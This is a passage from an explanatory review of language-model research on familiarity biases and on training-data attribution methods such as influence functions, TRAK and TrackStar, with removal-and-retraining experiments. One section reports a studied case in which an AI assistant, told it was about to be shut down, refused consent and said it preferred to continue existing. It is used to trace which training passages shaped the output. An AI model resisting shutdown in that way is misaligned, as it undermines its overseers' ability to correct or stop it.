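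Accuracy is a fairer test, because it can stay the same when the wrong options become more famous. On questions from MuSiQue, whose answers require combining several facts, four of the models gave these results:

| Wrong options | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.9% | 41.0% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| The three most popular | 45.5% | 42.0% | 33.6% | 31.1% |
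| One very popular, two moderately popular | 40.3% | 34.8% | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| All less popular than the right answer | 44.9% | 41.8% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

Three famous wrong options did not lower accuracy. Abdallah and colleagues suggest this may be because famous names that have little to do with the question are easy to rule out. A single very famous wrong option lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, possibly because it stood out more.

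Some stronger models lost accuracy when all the wrong options were famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1 to 58.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8 to 55.4, and the reasoning model o1-mini from 70.1 to 64.5.

The study also tried to rule out ignorance as the cause of the errors. When five models were given famous wrong options, they chose the right answer to only 52 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly without options. The multiple-choice format may account for some of that drop, and a comparison with the drop for random wrong options would show how much. Across all 22 models, about 29 per cent of the errors disappeared when the wrong options were less popular than the right one, but a model guessing at random among four options would correct a quarter of its errors on a second try.

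### When the right answer is unlikely text

A whole sentence can be familiar too. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested five models on tasks with one correct answer and a fixed procedure for finding it. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 did far better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

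| Task | GPT-4 accuracy, likely answer | GPT-4 accuracy, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The same effect appeared when the models counted the words in a list. Most of the models did best when the answer was a multiple of ten, which texts mention more often than other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in text than with how large it is (absolute correlations of 0.84 and 0.70).

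How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with a shift of 1, 3 or 13, the most common shifts online, but less than 3 per cent of those with any other shift.

McCoy and colleagues explain the preference for likely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a possible answer fits the input, and the second is how likely that answer is as text. In one test, the correct decoding was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". A shift of 13 turns "chanted" into "punagrq" and "changed" into "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose the sentence makes "changed" 50 times as likely as "chanted", while the model's imperfect reading of the letters favours "chanted" by 20 to 1. The odds of "chanted" are then 20 to 50, a probability of 29 per cent.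 If the model read the letters more reliably and favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, the probability would be 95 per cent. Its preference for likely text would be just as strong, but would rarely change the answer.

### Reasoning models and altered puzzles

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with a preview of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely, even though writing out the steps should make the decoding more reliable.

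On easier tests, o1 almost closed the gap between common and rare tasks. For example, it scored 100 per cent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent at forming them from the second letters, though it used far more tokens on the rare version. These near-perfect scores left no room for a difference, but gaps reappeared on harder tests. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

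More explicit instructions can also help with rare tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that automatically written instructions improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts. This may be because the instructions explained what to do when a shift ran past the end of the alphabet.

Reasoning helps less when the method itself is familiar. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes how o3 and Qwen3 32B used well-known solutions to puzzles even after small changes had made those solutions wrong. In one case, the prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the classic puzzle.

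In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 per cent on the real riddles and 50.7 per cent on the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5 per cent on those and 50.5 per cent on the real ones.

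To check whether the models had memorised the riddles, the team gave them the first 40 per cent of each one and asked for the rest. Models were more accurate on the riddles they could complete but less accurate on the altered versions of those riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least between real and altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. The models answered without extended reasoning and were asked for a one-sentence explanation, so more reasoning might narrow the gap.

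### What turns the effect on and off

When the input contains no evidence for any answer, a model's answer depends only on its biases. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked three small models which cipher shift had produced a string of random letters. Every shift was equally plausible, yet each model consistently chose some more often than others. The shifts chosen most often differed between models, so the frequency of each shift online is unlikely to be the full explanation.

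Clear evidence in the prompt can override a familiar fact, at least on simple questions. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on tables altered to contradict facts the models had learned. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to look up one cell. It lost 10 points on questions that required more complex reasoning, such as combining tables, and 19 on the hardest ones.

A model's preference for famous names becomes visible only when the familiar answer is wrong. For most pairs of countries, the familiar answer is also the right one, so the preference raises accuracy and looks like knowledge. An ordinary benchmark can therefore hide it.

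Larger models depend less on familiarity in comparisons because they make better use of the information they have learned. But size alone doesn't remove the effect, since some of the strongest models tested still chose famous wrong options and answered altered riddles incorrectly. Written reasoning helps most when a model can work out the answer step by step, as in decoding a cipher or comparing two heights. It helps less when the steps come from a familiar solution to a different problem.

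## How training documents are traced to outputs

Data attribution scores each training document by its effect on a particular output. Ideally, the score would be how much the loss on that output rises when researchers retrain the model without the document. Simply counting the documents that mention a fact treats them all alike and misses any document that helped the model without mentioning the fact.

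Directly measuring each training document's effect on a model's outputs would take one training run per document, and the corpus searched in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) contains 365 million passages. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect with influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

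### The influence formula

A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The influence of a training document *z* on an output *q* is

I(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

∇L(*q*) is the gradient of the loss on the output, and ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the document. Without H, the formula would multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add the products. A document would then score highly if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the output more probable.

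H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the corpus strongly constrains a parameter, so removing one document hardly changes it. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore gives less weight to such parameters and more to those that few documents constrain.

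Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula from the removal of a single document. In outline:

1. At the end of training, the gradients of all *n* documents add up to zero. Otherwise, another step could still lower the average loss.
2. Removing *z* leaves an imbalance of −∇L(*z*)/*n*. The parameters have to move by about H⁻¹∇L(*z*)/*n* before the gradients cancel again.
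3. Multiplying this move by ∇L(*q*) gives the change in the loss on the output, which is I(*z*, *q*)/*n*.

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, can be checked by hand. Suppose 90 of its 100 training documents depend only on *a* and the other 10 only on *b*. The loss on each document is half the squared distance between the parameter and the best value for that document, so training sets each parameter to the average of its best values, assumed here to be 0 for both. The best value is *a* = 1 for document A, one of the 90, and *b* = 1 for document B, one of the 10. The loss on the output is ½(*a* − 1)² + ½(*b* − 1)², so both documents support that output. The curvature of the average training loss is 0.9 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, the shares of documents that depend on each.

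| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss on the document | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Gradient of the loss on the output | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Product of the gradients, without H | 1 | 1 |
| Influence | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Estimated rise in loss after removal (influence/100) | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| Actual rise after retraining | 0.011 | 0.117 |

Document B has nine times the influence of document A because only nine other documents provide evidence about *b*. The estimate for B is somewhat too low because the formula extrapolates linearly from a very small change in the document's weight.

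Adding up influences can be far more misleading. The influences of the ten documents about *b* sum to zero because their gradients cancel at the end of training, but removing all ten would leave the model with no evidence about *b*.

### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. The main attribution methods replace it with something smaller.

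EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used, treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with 2 million. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each direction that the two matrices define. K-FAC is the same method without this correction.

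*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the model with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. This turns the model into a logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good attribution formula. TRAK compresses each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. It estimates the curvature from those products and averages the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.

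TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues, also compresses the gradients, but first divides each entry by its typical size during training. Its curvature estimate combines the gradients of training documents with those of the queries, the outputs that researchers want to trace. This gives less weight to anything the queries have in common, such as a shared sentence template. TrackStar then scales every gradient to the same length, so that documents with unusually large gradients don't rank near the top for every query.

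Gradient similarity, the cheapest method, leaves out the curvature altogether. In the two-parameter example, it gives A and B the same score.

BM25, the word-matching search formula, doesn't use the model. It gives more weight to rare words and less to matches in long documents. Repeating a word adds less and less to the score. With the settings in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count 2.2 times as much as one. BM25 would return the same list of documents for two models that had learned the same sentence from different documents. It is a useful baseline because a gradient-based method should reveal something that shared words don't.

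### What real networks do to the formula

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Developers usually stop training large models before that, and many parameter values may fit the data equally well. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, in which case H has no usable inverse.

The standard remedy, damping, adds a small positive number to the curvature in every direction, usually after replacing H with a related matrix that has no negative curvature. This makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the result approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit the document better while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to what they were. They expect this approach to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

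Even retraining a model without a document may not reveal that document's effect, because two runs on the same data can produce different models. If the random order of the documents changes an output more than removing one document does, a single retraining run can't measure the effect of the removal. Park and colleagues therefore averaged TRAK scores over several models. To test the scores, they trained models on random halves of the data and checked how well the summed scores of the examples in each half predicted the resulting model's outputs. TRAK did better than earlier influence methods on image classifiers and on BERT, a small language model.

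### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

A document can state a fact without having much effect on the model's answer. Chang and colleagues traced 5,415 facts through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, only two or three of which state any given fact. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding those sentences, but TrackStar was better at finding sentences that affect the prediction. The team measured this effect by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved sentence and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. The two kinds of sentence overlapped more in larger models and in models with more training.

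The number of sentences searched also matters. When TRAK had to pick the correct sentences out of about 300 candidates, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result) was 0.401. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, that fell to 0.001, the score it would get if the first correct result for every fact were in position 1,000.

TrackStar did not show the same advantage in another study. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced sentences it had written. One training step on BM25's top ten texts changed the probability of the sentence by 57.0 per cent on average, compared with 8.9 per cent for TrackStar's top ten and 8.8 per cent for ten random texts. These results aren't directly comparable with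 those of Chang and colleagues, who used a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters. Berdoz and colleagues also counted both increases and decreases in probability, and left out the part of TrackStar's curvature estimate that comes from the queries.

One method starts from the output and works back to the training texts. It briefly trains one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, then looks for the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. To test the method, researchers removed up to 100 of the top texts and retrained the model from scratch. This raised the loss on the output more than removing the texts chosen by BM25 or TrackStar did, but they tested only four outputs.

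### Checking attribution against removed data

One extra training step is a poor substitute for leaving data out from the start. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained pairs of models from scratch, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or stated particular facts. If only the full model got an example right, it had probably learned to do so from the removed sentences. The team then checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highly.

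The experiments used GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and another model trained on Wikipedia. The grammar tests used pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, mostly from BLiMP, so guessing scores 50 per cent. A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer first among all the options in three different wordings.

| Removed from training | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal |
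|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation or similar trigger | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Questions like "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Sentences like "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% |

Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on three of the grammatical patterns to about chance or below, but accuracy on facts fell by only 3 to 4 points. That drop is small given that the team removed every sentence they found that named both entities in a fact, and sentences that named just one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. They may have missed some names in unusual forms. The models could also have relied on general expectations about likely answers, as earlier experiments on facts had found.

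The two models differed on more facts than the net figure suggests. Of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered well enough to test, the full model recalled 261 that the filtered model did not. The net loss of 3.2 points is only about 100 facts, so the filtered model must have recalled about 160 that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer can help with a different question. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model may correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the changes in both directions may be random variation between training runs, since the team trained each model only once.

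For the examples that seemed to depend on the removed sentences, the team ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version than an incorrect one. With the best method, for sentences like "There are few cars", 86 per cent of the top ten contained the right pattern, but only 30 per cent did for reflexives. For facts, at most 35 per cent of the top ten from the openly licensed text named both entities, and 26 per cent of those from Wikipedia. K-FAC worked best for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while gradient similarity was weakest overall.

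Of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for each fact in Wikipedia, 19 per cent named both entities in the fact and 66 per cent named only one. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a sentence naming only one might mention Paris but not France. The method searched millions of sentences, so 19 per cent is still far better than chance.

The 66 per cent has at least two possible explanations. Sentences that name only Paris may really support the answer, by making the name more probable in general or by linking it to related words. But some of them probably rank highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a great deal of weight. About 22 per cent of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

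BM25 ranked the right sentences first for every reflexive, where a single word like "himself" identifies the pattern. It did worse than the influence methods on facts, but it was at a disadvantage because the ranking subtracted the score for one statement from the score for another. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the subtraction removes the effect of "Paris". BM25 improved substantially when the team used only the correct statement.

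### When the same fact appears in fifty documents

In a real corpus, many documents may state the same fact, and no one knows which of them a model learned it from. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the documents the team had written for them. One task used made-up functions that always return the same value, and another used rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue.

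The team varied the number of documents about each fact and measured recall. For example, if a fact had 50 documents, recall was the share of those 50 that appeared in the method's top 50 results. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero when the team added documents that copied the question's format but described a different function.

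BM25 continued to perform well in all these tests. The task suits it, because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the supporting documents. Still, the gradient methods missed a link that was explicit in the text.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the usual loss is −log *p*. They compare this with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Differentiating both with respect to *p* gives −1/*p* and −1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

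gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

The factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. The tokens that state a well-learned fact are often the ones the model predicts most confidently, so the usual loss almost erases their contribution. This may partly explain why repetition makes attribution harder, since a model that has read a fact 50 times tends to be more confident about it. TRAK uses log-odds but then multiplies by a version of the same factor, and dropping that step improved its results.

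The other problem is that averaging over all of a document's tokens can hide the few that score high. Suppose five tokens in a relevant document of 200 tokens each score 1 and the rest score 0. The document's average is 0.025, which is lower than that of an irrelevant document whose tokens all score 0.03. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raises the relevant document's score to 0.5 and leaves the irrelevant document's at 0.03.

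The two changes work best together. One test used gradient similarity, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added. Recall was 0.01 with the standard method. Keeping the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The changed loss also helped on an existing set of real-world facts, where the team removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. When they removed the largest number of documents, accuracy fell by 40 per cent using the new version of TRAK to rank them, compared with 8 per cent using the original. Selecting tokens made little difference there, so its success in CATT may depend on the evidence being concentrated in a few words. Selecting tokens also requires choosing how many to keep, and outside a benchmark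 there are no known answers to guide that choice. Both tests used fine-tuned models, so they don't show how well the changes work for pretraining.

### What a list of influential documents can support

The documents listed as "most influential" for an answer are those in the search that, by one method's estimate, would have affected the answer most if given slightly more weight in training. They need not state the answer, and the model might well have given the same answer without them. The search may also have covered only part of the corpus, as in the work by Grosse and colleagues.

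A low influence score doesn't show that a document's content was unimportant. If fifty documents state a fact, removing any one of them may change nothing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, warns that influence functions can miss such redundant groups. It adds that its own retraining check doesn't show that the scores predict how large the effect of removing documents will be.

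Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and scored training examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the highest-scoring examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their responses to encourage or discourage declining changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they predicted the effects of deletion poorly.

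*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that attribution should be judged by whether it helps developers choose training data. A list of influential documents from one training run is of limited use for this, because a model may have nothing more to learn from text it has already learned from. Developers would need to work out what made those documents useful, turn that into a general rule for selecting text, and test the rule on new data.

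Zachary Coalson and colleagues studied a small model that produced toxic text. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed together toxic passages, common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers separated these and penalised only about 2 per cent of the tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

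Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say they would be proved wrong if rules derived from attribution failed to select better training data than simpler methods, such as a classifier that rates text quality. Both approaches would have to use the same total computation, including the computation used for attribution, which could otherwise go toward more training.

This is a sensible test for a developer with a limited budget, but it doesn't show whether an attribution is true. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that a change to the data can help even if the explanation behind it is wrong. For example, favouring documents with many place names might improve a model's geography because those documents happen to be well written.

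## What attribution and removal experiments find

Grosse and colleagues traced the same outputs in models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and read the training passages with the highest influence scores. For small models, these passages often contained the model's answer or at least shared its words, as we would expect if a model mostly repeats its training text. This was much less common for large models.

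In one exchange, a user told an AI assistant that it was about to be shut down and asked for its consent. The assistant refused and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. The table compares passages that ranked near the top for this output and two others.

| Output | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to be shut down | News about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing" | A scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew must leave |
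| The solution to a sum about selling clips | A lawsuit over the clips that held up a lift | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group of girls |
| Code for binary search, with single letters as variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | Binary search in another programming language |

The small model's passages shared words with the output, such as "continue", "existing" and "clips", while the large model's passages shared a theme or a method with it. For simple facts (for example, that economists often measure inflation with the Consumer Price Index), the top passages for models of every size usually contained the answer.

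These are selected examples. Grosse and colleagues chose the binary search code, which ranked third, because it was interesting. In a more systematic test, they took the ten English passages with the most influence on the refusal and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same exchange. That influence was almost zero in the smallest model but grew with model size. The passages and the translations have hardly any words in common, so shared words can't explain this.

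The outputs also did not seem to come from one or two passages. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 means that one more copy of the passage in the training data would make the whole output about 11 per cent more probable, which is a small change for a paragraph of text. Famous quotations were an exception. When the model completed the Gettysburg Address, the 100 highest-scoring passages all contained nearly the same text, so the method can detect memorisation when it is this obvious.

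The large models were much less flexible about word order. Grosse and colleagues wrote artificial training sentences about an invented politician and measured their influence on the statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Rewording a sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence did not lower it further. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, not from its link to the presidency. Similarly, passages in which English came before Mandarin influenced a translation into Mandarin far more than the same passages in the opposite order.

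This matches the reversal curse seen in tests of factual knowledge. Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents the preceding words in its lower layers and predicts the exact next words in its upper layers. Learning to predict the name from the office would then change different parameters than learning to predict the office from the name.

### Documents that contain a method

A document can help with a maths problem without containing its answer. Suppose the problem is to find the slope of the line through the points (3, 5) and (7, 17). The answer is the change in height divided by the horizontal distance, (17 − 5) / (7 − 3) = 3. A document with the general formula, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), contains none of these numbers but is equally useful for any other pair of points. Knowledge of how to do something, rather than of a particular fact, is called procedural knowledge.

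Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. Both models had to calculate slopes, and the smaller one also had to do two-step arithmetic, while the larger one had to solve linear equations. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by how much each influenced the model's answers, including the written steps.

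| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documents containing a method included a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line from two points, and an exam question about the slope formula. A document with a strong influence on one slope question tended to have a strong influence on the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents from one another. Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the maths problems but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation between the documents' influence on one question and on another. Some of the correlation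 among the real problems, though, seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

The low figures for maths answers are informative only if the sample contained those answers. A keyword search found few of the answers for slopes and equations, so these had little chance of ranking highly. Arithmetic is a better test, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the search found documents that contained the answer to a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but ranked below the top 500.

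The sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of the data used to pretrain such models. If the models relied on a few rare documents for each maths problem, the sample would probably have missed them, and the top 500 would only be the most influential documents in the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and sums with small numbers are not rare. They did not retrain the models without these documents, and they left out the fine-tuning data, from which the models may have learned to write out their steps.

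Some sources mattered more for maths than their size would suggest. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as a random draw would have. Code was also over-represented, both among the documents that most raised the probability of the models' answers and among those that most lowered it.

### Searching for exact copies

A search for identical wording can cover a whole corpus, because it requires no gradients. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares a response from one of Ai2's OLMo models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data, in about 4.5 seconds. It uses the sorted index from infini-gram and works in five steps:

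1. For each position in the response, the program finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also occurs word for word in the training data. It drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies the unigram probabilities of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. For a response of 450 tokens, it keeps 23.
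3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the words of the prompt and the response.

In one case, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and one line of its solution appeared word for word in the post-training data. The line calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. This match doesn't contradict the results on procedural knowledge, because the line is a standard calculation and only one step of the solution. A model that had learned the method would write this line whether or not it had memorised it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output, or even as evidence that the output is true.

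A failure to find a match is just as hard to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on pieces of 7 tokens but often failed to rank the true source first for pieces longer than 15, even though the program was essentially the same. Each new name interrupts the match, and longer pieces contain more renamed variables.

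*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and found little copying in any language. Of the tokens that matched, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 per cent were in its decision. But a decision is presumably only a few words long, so it could not have contained many of the matching tokens.

### A rare construction without examples

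Removing text and retraining a model gives stronger evidence of what it needs than a list of influential documents does. Grammar suits this kind of experiment because software can find most of the sentences that follow a given pattern.

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", even though "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun and numbers usually come before adjectives. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 examples of this construction in a corpus of 100 million words. They trained small models on the corpus with and without these examples, then tested the models on new ones. To get an item right, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would get one item in 16 right.

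| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained on the full corpus | About 70% |
| Trained without the 2,448 examples | 47% |
| 2-gram and 4-gram models of the full corpus | 0% |

The software may have missed a few examples, so Misra and Mahowald checked whether a few could make a difference. They left 300 examples of a scrambled version, such as "a five beautiful days", in the corpus in place of the real construction. The models hardly learned the scrambled version any better, which suggests that leftover examples don't explain the 47 per cent.

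The pair also removed related constructions to see which ones affected the models' scores. The models scored the phrase lower when the corpus lacked expressions like "a few days" and sentences like "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural amount as a single thing. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they look more like the phrase being tested.

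A simple statistic also had a large effect. In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. When Misra and Mahowald removed text until the two were equally common in that position, the score fell for both their models and a 4-gram model. Part of what the models learned was therefore still which words follow which, but across whole classes of words. The toy corpus of cats and dogs gave a similar result when "dog" and "cat" shared their counts.

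The variety of the examples also mattered. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples into two halves of 1,224, one with more varied words than the other, and trained models on each. The models usually learned the construction better from the more varied half.

### When indirect evidence fails

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, obtained much weaker results with invented words. They added sentences containing these words to 16 million words of Wikipedia, repeating each sentence up to 100 times, and trained a small model on the combined text. They then ran seven tests, each for a different grammatical pattern. One tested whether the model preferred "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself".

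| Added sentence | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The correct test sentence itself | wug has devoted herself | Accuracy generally rose with repetition |
| Same structure, different words | wug is painting herself | Accuracy rose for four of the seven patterns |
| Different structure | wug judges her work | Little or no gain for most patterns |

Indirect evidence misled the model in one case. The sentence "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" implies that "wug" takes an object, because "what" is its object, but no word follows "wug". The more often such sentences appeared in the training data, the more the model preferred "wug" without an object. It seems to have learned from the word's position rather than the sentence's grammatical structure.

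The design also removed clues that ordinary text provides, because the invented words were artificial tags without a plural "s". In a follow-up, Oba and colleagues used invented words that looked like English and had normal endings. On three of the patterns, models then scored between 81 and 91 per cent before training on any sentences with the new words, probably because the "s" showed which words were plural.

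### Finding the evidence with influence functions

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* instead used influence functions to search for helpful sentences. It studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, the researchers set aside the sentences that contained it and ranked the rest by how much they strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained the model.

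Removing the sentences chosen by influence score for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not simply picked generally useful sentences. Influence scores identified large groups of sentences that mattered here, although Luo and colleagues found that they can be a poor guide to the effects of deletion.

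One pattern concerned sentences like "Carla had explained that Samuel has discussed her", where "herself" would be wrong. An influential sentence was "Louise assumes that Warren is behind it and confronts him". It has a similar clause after "that", but it lacks other features of the pattern and shares few words with the test sentence. Influential sentences generally shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random sentences did. For the 11 patterns where the researchers could compare structure, the influential sentences had more of the required structure than random ones, typically 4.7 times as much.

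The experiment left direct examples of each pattern in the corpus, so it shows that indirect evidence helps, but not that it would be enough by itself. Accuracy also tended to fall most on patterns that the models had barely learned in the first place.

When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the direct examples, accuracy on three of their four patterns fell to about chance or below. This result can be reconciled with the success with "a beautiful five days" because the experiments differ in what they left in the corpus. Every word of "a beautiful five days" is common elsewhere, and Misra and Mahowald's corpus also contained about 55,000 phrases like "a few days". Reflexives depend on a handful of words such as "himself", so removing the pattern probably also removes most of what a model could learn about those words. The invented words of Oba and colleagues pose a similar problem, since the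 model can learn about each one only from at most 100 repetitions of a sentence.

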